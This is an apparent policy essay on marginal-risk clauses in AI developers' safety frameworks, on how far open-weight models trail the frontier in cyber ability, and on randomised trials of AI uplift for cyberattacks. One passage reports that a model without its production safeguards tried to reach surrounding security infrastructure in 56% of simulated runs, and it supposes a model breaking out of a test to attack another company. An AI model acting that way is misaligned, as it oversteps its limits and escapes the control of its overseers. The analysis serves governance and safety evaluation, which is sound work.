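With A's safeguards at 60% and B's at 95%, B's marginal risk is zero. It would still be zero if B lowered its safeguards to 60%, because attackers would gain nothing by switching to B. In this simplified world, B's extra protection no longer prevents any attacks, but it costs B money and blocks some legitimate customers.

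If B relaxes its safeguards, A's marginal risk also falls. While B blocks 95%, A's model accounts for 35 extra successful attacks a year. If B blocks only 60%, this number falls to zero, even though A has not improved its safeguards. A can then cite B's safeguards to defend its own.

Suppose next that each developer regards two extra successful attacks a year as too few to matter. B relaxes to blocking 58% of attempts. Without A's model, 42 attempts would now succeed, so A decides it can block 56% and allow 44. B then compares itself with A again, and the process repeats. After five rounds, A blocks 40% of attempts and B 42%, and 60 attacks succeed each year, even though every step met the limit of two. The table shows the results of this rule and three others, assuming that a developer that must stay more protective than its rival blocks one percentage point more.

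| Rule after A's release | A blocks | B blocks | Successful attacks per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither developer relaxes | 60% | 95% | 40 |
| Each may add two successful attacks | 40% | 42% | 60 |
| Each must stay more protective than the other to relax | 60% | 61% | 40 |
| B must stay more protective, but A may add two | 55% | 57% | 45 |

OpenAI's condition about staying more protective stops the decline in safeguards if every developer adopts it. Any developer that relaxes its safeguards must then keep them stronger than another developer's, so the weakest safeguards on the market never get weaker. If only B adopts the condition, B can't drop below A, but it can follow A down, staying one point above. If A later improves its safeguards to 90%, B has to move above 90% again, because OpenAI says it will "keep" its safeguards at the more protective level.

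The effect of the condition about overall risk depends on the reference point. If B measures each adjustment against the risk just before it, B can add two attacks every time. If B measures all its adjustments against the risk just before the first one, it can add only two in total. A would then have to stop soon after B, since its own rule lets it go only two points below B. A single developer with a fixed reference point can therefore limit another that follows a marginal-risk rule. OpenAI's clause doesn't specify a reference point, and adding one would be an easy improvement.

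Public acknowledgement doesn't set a minimum level of protection, but it gives customers and governments a chance to object, which may be enough to deter a company that cares about its reputation. It also gives company A a convenient public record that company B has lowered its safeguards.

These rules are harder to apply to real products than to percentages. One company may rely on refusals and another on identity checks, and no common scale exists for comparing how protective they are. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance those safeguards must provide, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". A promise to be more protective than a rival has the same problem. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would help with part of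 the comparison. Much of the rest, such as how quickly a rival detects and bans malicious users, is hard to see from outside.

The two models can also differ in capability, because OpenAI's clause applies when a rival's model is High or Critical, and those levels cover a wide range. A rival's barely Critical model could allow OpenAI to weaken safeguards on a far more dangerous one. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but only if OpenAI compares the two models' abilities and not just their levels. Google's wording is better on this point because it refers to models that are "similarly capable".

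### Anthropic's move away from unilateral commitments

Anthropic's original promise did not depend on what its rivals did. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of the company's policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that approach on 24 February 2026.

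Anthropic says it made the change because the risk to society depends on what all developers do, which creates a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not.

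Competition may not have been the only reason. A promise to pause at a threshold is hard to keep if the company can't tell whether its models have crossed it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

Anthropic now formally considers marginal risk in its decisions. The company defines a marginal-risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it finds that the absolute risk from the industry's systems is high and uses such an argument to help justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how that comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out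 the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

These requirements cover procedure and disclosure. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic can use the argument without having to stay more protective than its rival. But every three to six months it must report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards for each threat it analyses. In the two-developer case, Anthropic's rules would allow successful attacks to rise from 40 to 60, but its reports ought to show that rise even if each one described the latest increase as small. Outsiders could then act on this information, provided that the company's estimates are good and the redactions don't hide them.

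Comparison with rivals can also make Anthropic's rules stricter. If Anthropic has built or is about to build what it calls a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it commits to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Such conditional promises could move A and B back up towards 95%, but each would need reliable information about the other. Anthropic warns that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which scenario applies.

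This policy has no separate threshold for cyber capability. Its four thresholds concern existing chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. "Highly capable" refers to the research threshold, so a large lead in hacking ability alone would not trigger the commitment to delay. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version, with these four thresholds, as current on 2 December 2026. Hacking ability can still matter indirectly, because a misaligned system that is good at hacking has more ways to sabotage its developer.

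Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work", and security professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In November the company postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be extended if safety and security progress was not satisfactory by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

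No cyber threshold in the policy required either step. Anthropic can therefore act before a model reaches a predefined level, as it did in November, but it could also loosen the restrictions without reference to any published threshold. The delay also shows that a company can accept the downsides of waiting even after it has stopped promising to wait.

### The argument over marginal-risk clauses

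The collective-action argument is strongest against a developer's unconditional promise to stop. If a careful developer leaves the market and a careless one takes its customers, attackers still have a capable model and the careful developer has less influence over what happens next. Google similarly warns that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them. NIST, the US standards agency, also considers marginal risk in its draft guidance on AI misuse.

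The main objection is that every developer can make the same argument. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* called comparison with other available models a slippery slope. In the two-developer case, each company treats the other's weak safeguards as fixed, when they are partly a response to its own. Whether a rival's risk exists "unavoidably", to use Anthropic's word, depends on how the rival released its model. If the rival has published the weights, the risk is unavoidable because nobody can recall the copies. The risk is much less unavoidable if the rival runs the model on its own servers, since it could tighten the safeguards at any time under pressure from customers, regulators or other developers.

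Supporters of the clauses can reply that the conditions keep developers from weakening their safeguards one after another. For OpenAI's clause, this is true only if other developers accept an equivalent condition, and Google and Anthropic have not. Supporters can also reply that a safeguard which stops no attacks only blocks security workers and ordinary programmers. This is a better reply, but it depends on attackers switching freely between models. Suppose that a fifth of attackers can use only B's model, perhaps because A does not operate in their country, and that they make 20 attempts a year. One attempt succeeds when B blocks 95% and eight succeed when B blocks 60%, so B's stronger safeguards prevent seven attacks a year.

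The collective-action argument also doesn't justify everything these clauses allow. It gives a careful developer a reason to keep working when others won't stop, but the developer can do so without weakening its safeguards. To justify weakening them, the developer has to show that the current safeguards do more harm to legitimate users than good against attackers. More narrowly, it could give verified defenders wider access, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, and keep the general safeguards unchanged.

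Marginal-risk reasoning works least well when the model itself is the attacker. A criminal who can't use B's model may turn to A's, so A's weak safeguards can reduce the value of B's. But if B's model breaks out of a test and attacks another company, the attack is just as harmful however weak A's safeguards are. The risks from the two models then add up, and the formula based on the weaker safeguard no longer applies. OpenAI reported that in tests prompted by the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of simulated runs, while Astra never did.

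Google's framework mostly limits comparisons with rivals to misuse. It lists rivals' capabilities and safeguards among the things Google may consider when assessing misuse, but not when assessing misalignment or automated AI research. It still allows comparisons with other developers when deciding how well to protect models in those two areas from theft. OpenAI's clause covers every tracked category, including AI self-improvement. The clause should exclude safeguards against a model's own unauthorised actions, because OpenAI needs those however carelessly its competitors behave.

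## Open-weight models and the rise of the baseline

Nobody can withdraw published weights, so an open-weight model stays in the baseline permanently, and each more capable release raises that baseline. A relative threshold measured against this baseline rises with it, so new models must be increasingly capable to cross it. If open-weight models trail the frontier (the most capable models of the day) by a steady distance, a threshold that requires a larger lead will never be crossed, however dangerous frontier models become.

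### How far open-weight models trail

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of that distance in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models, whose parameters stay with the developer. The main test had 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and breaking into websites. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

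| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None (worse than Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the open-weight lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. This estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier.

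The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a network run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task versus $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 versus $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 network runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which narrows the practical gap on any task that V4-Pro sometimes solves.

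AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its setup to them. It considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has few networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The newsletter Import AI (2026) favours a broader explanation, that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than proprietary ones. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

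American testers found a similar lag in cyber ability and longer lags in general ability. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a model four months older, in cyber ability, but level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

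The next strong open-weight model came within weeks. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and has since released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
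|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model ran code of its choice | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model of any kind to do that, in April, so by this measure the lag was about three months. But the best closed models finished in six or seven attempts out of ten, and K3 never reached the final stage of ExploitBench, the test of browser-engine flaws that OpenAI later used on Astra. The lag is therefore short when measured by an open-weight model's first success, and longer when measured by reliable success. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rates K3 as much more reliable than earlier open-weight models over long sessions, but says the model's research into software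 flaws stopped short of a proven security impact.

By late November, AISI's blog listed no newer comparison of open and closed models. The closed frontier has meanwhile advanced to Astra and its successor, so nobody has published how far open models lag behind it now.

### How fast the frontier moves

Converting a lag in months into a lead in ability requires knowing how fast models improve. AISI measures this with time horizons, which express a model's ability as the time a human would need for the same work. It estimates how long each short task would take a human expert, using timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses the model's results to calculate the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5.

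According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the frontier's time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI calculates a similar rate, 4.2 months, from results by METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 for offensive cyber tasks.

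The 4.7-month figure may already be out of date, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI can't determine how far the model's horizon extends.

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the frontier horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. It also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra computing power. AISI did not convert this into a doubling time and has not published a newer estimate than 4.7 months. If that estimate held for the same period, a 60% steeper trend would mean a doubling every 2.9 months. This is only a rough guide, since the two estimates cover different models.

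### Why the lead stays constant

Let C₀ be the frontier's ability today, measured as a time horizon, and suppose that it doubles every D months. After *t* months it is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/D).

If the best open-weight model trails by L months, its ability at that moment is what the frontier's was L months earlier:

B(t) = C₀ × 2^((t − L)/D).

Dividing one by the other gives the frontier's lead over the baseline:

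C(t) / B(t) = 2^(L/D).

Because *t* cancels out, the lead stays the same however far both have advanced. With D at 4.7 months, a lag of 4 months gives a lead of 1.8 times, and a lag of 7 months gives 2.8 times. Over two years, the frontier's horizon grows by 2^(24/4.7), or about 34 times, so a horizon of 2 hours becomes 69 hours. With a 4-month lag, the public model's horizon grows from 1.1 hours to 38 over the same period.

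A regulator might restrict any model whose horizon is at least four times that of the best open-weight model. A fourfold lead requires a lag of at least 2D, which is 9.4 months here. With lags of 4 to 7 months, no model crosses the threshold. With the 10-month lag at the top of AISI's range for 2025, the lead would have been 4.4-fold, so the rule would have restricted the frontier models of 2025 but not the much more capable ones of 2026.

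The result is sensitive to D:

| Doubling time D | Lead at L = 4 | Lead at L = 7 | Lead at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 5.7 months | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 2.9 months | 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.9 |

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller lead. If D fell from 8 months to 4.7 while the lag fell from 7 months to 4, the lead would stay at 1.8. The last row also shows that the lead could plausibly cross the threshold of four, as it would with a 7-month lag at the faster pace.

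By contrast, a threshold stated as a fixed difference in hours, such as ten, would eventually trigger, because the gap between the frontier and the public model grows from 0.9 hours to 31 in the two-year example. Regulators can't rely on a growing gap when they measure success at one particular attack, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. For example, once a novice with public tools succeeds 90% of the time, no model can add 15 percentage points.

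### What would break the formula

The formula assumes steady growth, a constant lag and open-weight developers who keep publishing. A sudden jump at the frontier breaks the first assumption. If one closed model triples the frontier's ability overnight, its lead rises from 1.8 to 5.4, above the threshold of four. When public models make the same jump four months later, the lead falls back to 1.8, below the threshold, so the closed model's developer could drop the safeguards.

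If open-weight developers stopped publishing models, because of a new law or a change of business plan, the baseline would stop rising and the lag would grow by a month every month. Starting from a lag of 4 months, the lead would reach four after another 5.4 months, and a relative threshold would then start to restrict frontier models. The threshold's effect on American developers could therefore depend on which models a few Chinese companies decide to release openly.

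The formula also leaves out safeguards. CAISI tested the US models without their system-level safeguards, but ordinary attackers have to deal with them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks, and anyone running the model can remove its refusals. For an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, the open-weight model may already be the better tool, in which case the frontier model's lead in usable attacking power would be less than 1.

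Finally, a time horizon doesn't measure harm. A 1.8-fold lead may matter little between horizons of 10 and 18 minutes but a great deal between 11 and 20 hours, since AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete all of The Last Ones.

### Five small steps

The same problem appears without exponential growth. Suppose the threshold is an uplift of more than 15 percentage points. A novice using the tools of the baseline year breaks into a given network 10% of the time, and five successive open-weight releases each add 10 percentage points.

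| Release | Novice's success rate | Uplift over the moving baseline | Uplift over the frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 30% | 10 points | 20 points (crossed) |
| 3 | 40% | 10 points | 30 points (crossed) |
| 4 | 50% | 10 points | 40 points (crossed) |
| 5 | 60% | 10 points | 50 points (crossed) |

With the moving baseline, each release joins the baseline before the next one arrives, and none crosses the threshold, even though success has risen sixfold by the end. The second release and every later one cross it if the baseline is frozen.

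The moving baseline also rewards developers for splitting their progress across smaller releases. A single release that took the novice from 10% to 30% would cross the threshold, but two releases a month apart that produced the same total gain would not. *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, makes this point and adds that the increases add up across developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. The post suggests limiting the rate of increase instead, though only for a developer that has no others to compare itself with. Such a limit would close the loophole if it applied to the whole market. If the five releases came four months apart and the regulator allowed a total rise of 15 points in any twelve months, the second release would exceed the limit.

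The second developer could fairly complain that its model added no more than the first. Williams and colleagues discuss a legal parallel in which a worker has been employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure there. Some courts would hold all of them liable anyway, because otherwise none would be liable for an illness they jointly caused.

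### The academic debate over marginal risk

Researchers argued for comparing models with what already exists before AI models were capable of serious hacking. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked how much open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse already posed by closed models or older technology such as web search. They were responding to studies that showed a model could produce dangerous information but didn't check whether the same information was on Wikipedia.

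"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposed six steps for assessing any claim about misuse, which are to describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily new defences could meet it, and state the assumptions. Of seven earlier studies it checked against these steps, six were incomplete. The paper concluded that those six had not shown an increase in risk, not that they were wrong.

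Kapoor and colleagues then examined one cyber threat, the automated discovery of software flaws, and judged that open-weight models added little risk. As of February 2024, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this discovery with open-weight models. Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws, and defenders could use the same tools and models to fix them. The judgement depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improvements in models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

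Their finding is now out of date, since Kimi K3 can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. Their method is still useful because it requires analysts to revisit the assumptions. For example, the assumption about access now depends on the lag between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent. AISI describes these months as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare, an advantage they would lose if the lag disappeared.

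Critics of marginal risk object mainly to its use as a standing rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that taking existing models as the baseline could easily let total risk grow exponentially, and singles out open-weight developers who compare each release with their own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues fear a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. The formula and the five releases support these concerns, since the marginal risk measured against a moving baseline can stay small and steady while total risk multiplies.

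The argument gets worse if developers may also include models that don't exist yet in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves open whether to count competitors' expected systems, and cautions that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. With a 4-month lag, any frontier developer could say that public models will soon do whatever its own model does. It would often be right, but defenders need those four months.

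Defenders of the moving baseline can reply that blocking one model prevents few attacks when an equally capable one is already public, an argument companies also make about safeguards. Besides the effort of switching between models, Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know which public model is dangerous, and that two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either is alone. A release that looks redundant in a head-to-head test could therefore still add risk.

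Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report on its members' rules, says a static baseline could handicap careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards, while a moving one may permit "risk creep". The Forum left the choice open. A regulator could avoid the handicap and keep a static baseline by considering rivals only after a model has crossed the threshold, as Google does for cyber. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk from all models before it becomes unacceptable. To do the latter, developers need to measure the total risk, which they can't do by comparing a new model with other recent ones.

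### Why a frozen baseline wears out

Freezing the baseline at C₀ stops the relative threshold from creeping upward because it makes the threshold absolute. Four times the baseline is then a fixed level of ability, 4C₀.

A baseline fixed at an earlier date becomes harder to reproduce over time. To measure what novices could do without AI, testers need novices who did not learn to program with AI, as well as search engines and hacking tools that do not include it. Such people and tools are harder to find each year. A baseline of old closed models is no easier to reproduce because developers regularly retire them, as Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024. Testers can use scores recorded at the time, but these cover only the tasks used then, which later models may solve every time or may have seen in training.

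Even a perfectly preserved baseline stops being useful as a filter. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, frontier models pass a threshold of four times the frozen baseline after 9.4 months. The best open-weight models follow 4 to 7 months later, so a model that anyone can download exceeds the threshold within about 16 months of the freeze. Soon nearly every new model exceeds it, and the threshold no longer distinguishes between them. Adding levels at 16 and 64 times the baseline would help for a while, but at the same pace the frontier would pass a new level about every nine months.

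Open-weight models could solve part of the observation problem. Because nobody can alter or withdraw copies that have been downloaded, a regulator could name one model as the baseline and keep running it on every new task. The regulator would also have to hold the tools and the token limit constant. AISI found that one recent frontier model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when testers raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. That sixfold gain, with no change to the model, would be more than enough to cross a fourfold threshold.

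## The RAND trial of AI uplift in people attempting cyberattacks

Applying a relative threshold requires measuring uplift, most directly with a randomised trial. RAND ran such a trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 and found no clear uplift for whole attacks, but the trial was too small to rule out a large effect. Four weeks after publishing it, RAND reported that newer AI agents could solve all the trial's challenges with almost no human help.

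### Design and results

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) divided 157 participants equally between a group with AI and a control group without it. The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a cybersecurity background. They had eight hours to work on challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a sequence of steps that makes up a complete attack.

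The AI group used chatbots based on leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The control group had no AI, so the trial's baseline resembles the one Google uses, a world without generative AI. Amazon's threshold requires measuring what one model adds beyond its rivals, which the trial did not do.

Uplift in completing whole chains was generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced the differences even if AI had no effect. The estimates for novices were larger than those for technical participants:

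| Measure | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in completing the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

RAND calls this limited evidence that novices gain more. The speed differences were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they include only people who finished. If AI helps slower people finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the gain.

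Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, but the trial was too small to show whether success was impossible or just rare. If none of 78 people with AI completed a chain, the true completion rate could still be as high as 3.8%, at the 95% confidence level. At 100,000 attempts a year against equally difficult targets, that rate would mean about 3,800 successful attacks.

The novices' uplift was strongest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, where AI gives people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. A threshold based on completed attacks would miss much of this effect, even though the effect could increase the number of people who attempt attacks.

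### How many participants a trial needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the success rate without AI, *p*₁, and the rate with it, *p*₂. A standard approximation is

n = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance, called the trial's power, of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a rise from 10% to 15%, the trial needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or 683 people per group.

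| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 10% | 15% | About 680 |
| 20% | 38% | About 96 |
| 55% | 64% | About 460 |
| 10% | 62% | About 10 |

The RAND trial had about 78 people per group across all skill levels. If half of them were novices, each group would have had 39. If 20% of the novices without AI and 38% of those with AI completed the easiest chain, the uplift would be 18 points. A trial with that many novices would detect a true effect of that size only 43% of the time. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 38 points, so the data would be compatible both with AI making no difference and with AI almost tripling novices' success rate.

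Showing that novices gain more than technical people is even harder, because it requires comparing two uncertain uplifts. If technical participants' success rate rose from 50% to 55%, a trial would need about 415 people in each of four groups, or 1,660 in total, to detect the 13-point difference between their uplift and the novices'.

The last two rows of the table use the invented novice from the office-network example. Compared with today's tools without AI, the new model raises this novice's success rate from 10% to 62%, which even a tiny trial should detect (though the formula is only rough for such small groups). When the baseline includes a rival model, the success rate rises only from 55% to 64%, and the trial needs about 46 times as many people. A moving baseline therefore makes uplift smaller and harder to measure, because halving the uplift roughly quadruples the number of participants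 needed.

A threshold also has to apply to a particular model, but RAND tested several. If the AI group had split evenly among the five named models, only about 16 people would have used each one.

### Trials before and since

People have been running experiments of this kind since at least June 2023, when researchers had participants play cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines (DFRLab, *Hacking with AI*, 2024). A year later, Meta tested its Llama 3 405B model on 62 employee volunteers, half of them experts in offensive security (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). Each volunteer spent an hour on one hacking challenge without a language model, then an hour on a different challenge with Llama. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

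Meta's study had no separate control group. Everyone worked for an hour without the model and then for an hour with it. Practice in the first hour could therefore explain some of the novices' gain, while some volunteers may have rushed the second hour because they had meetings to attend. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that the study could detect only large effects.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found clearer signs of uplift with mid-2025 models. It compared novices who had help from AI-generated code with novices who had only the internet. Across 101 attempts by 38 people, the novices with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). But a second analysis, which combined separate results for the eight tasks, did not find a significant effect. A regulator and a developer could therefore use the trial to support opposite conclusions.

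Experienced people can also gain a lot from AI. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 penetration testers (people who hack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses) into 20 pairs of similar experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, running on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model. The other could not use any language model. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical network.

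| Result | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for security findings | 66 | 27 | 76 (one run) |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

The person with AI outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a result like this would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. Small trials can therefore measure uplift if it is large enough. However, the highest individual score, 158, came from someone without AI.

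Absolute and relative thresholds would also have given different results in this trial. The agent failed to reach the internal network in its only run alone, so it would have failed an absolute test that required such access. People with the agent got in 65% of the time, compared with 15% for those without it, an uplift of 50 percentage points. A single run is weak evidence about P(M), but the result shows why a poor score for a model working alone doesn't rule out uplift.

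The evidence on who gains most from AI is mixed. In Che and colleagues' trial, weaker performers benefited disproportionately. But *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit in a live hacking contest depended strongly on the user's expertise. Company thresholds that consider only novices could miss a large gain among professionals.

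Contest results can't show how much AI improves performance, because teams choose whether to use it. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Those teams may have done well because of AI, or they may have been strong teams that were also keen to use it, and randomly assigning who gets AI makes it possible to distinguish between these explanations.

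### What "significant uplift" could mean in law

RAND recommends that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models provide. If a law went further and restricted models that give "significant" uplift, it would have to define the word as either statistically significant or large enough to matter. Statistical significance depends partly on the number of participants, so a half-point uplift can be significant in a large trial while an 18-point uplift may not be in a small one.

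*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that Amazon's policy leaves the same gap, even though it relies on uplift trials to quantify "material uplift". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven companies had reported such a trial by July 2025. Anthropic ran that trial, which tested planning the acquisition of bioweapons and had 8 to 10 people per group.

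A workable law would need a margin *d* and a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose the margin is 10 points and a trial produces the illustrative result above, an estimate of 18 points with an interval from −2 to 38. The verdict depends on what the law asks for:

| Legal rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Restrict the model if the estimate is above 10 points | Restrict |
| Restrict the model only if the whole interval is above 10 points | Don't restrict |
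| Allow release only if the whole interval is below 10 points | Don't allow release |

Developers benefit from small, imprecise trials if a regulator has to prove that uplift exceeds the margin, but they have a reason to run large ones if they must prove that it is below the margin. They are also better placed than a regulator to pay for the trial and to supply both a fixed version of the model and a copy without safeguards. Developers should therefore bear the burden of proof for models near a dangerous threshold, as the Beijing signatories proposed for their red lines. A trial that finds no uplift should count in the developer's favour only if it was large enough to detect uplift at the margin.

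The law would require developers to show that a model's uplift is below the margin, not that it is zero. If 20% of people succeed with or without the model, a trial with about 250 people per group has an 80% chance of producing an interval for uplift that lies wholly below 10 percentage points. Yu and colleagues paid each participant 1,000 yuan. At that rate, paying 500 people would cost 500,000 yuan, or roughly $70,000, which is a small sum for a frontier developer, although recruiting specialists could cost far more. If a model really gives 5 points of uplift, showing that it is below the margin would take about 1,100 people per group.

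Even then, the trial would cover only the attacks and people it included. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on others. The 16 trials the interviewees discussed, on subjects from biology to education, had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs.

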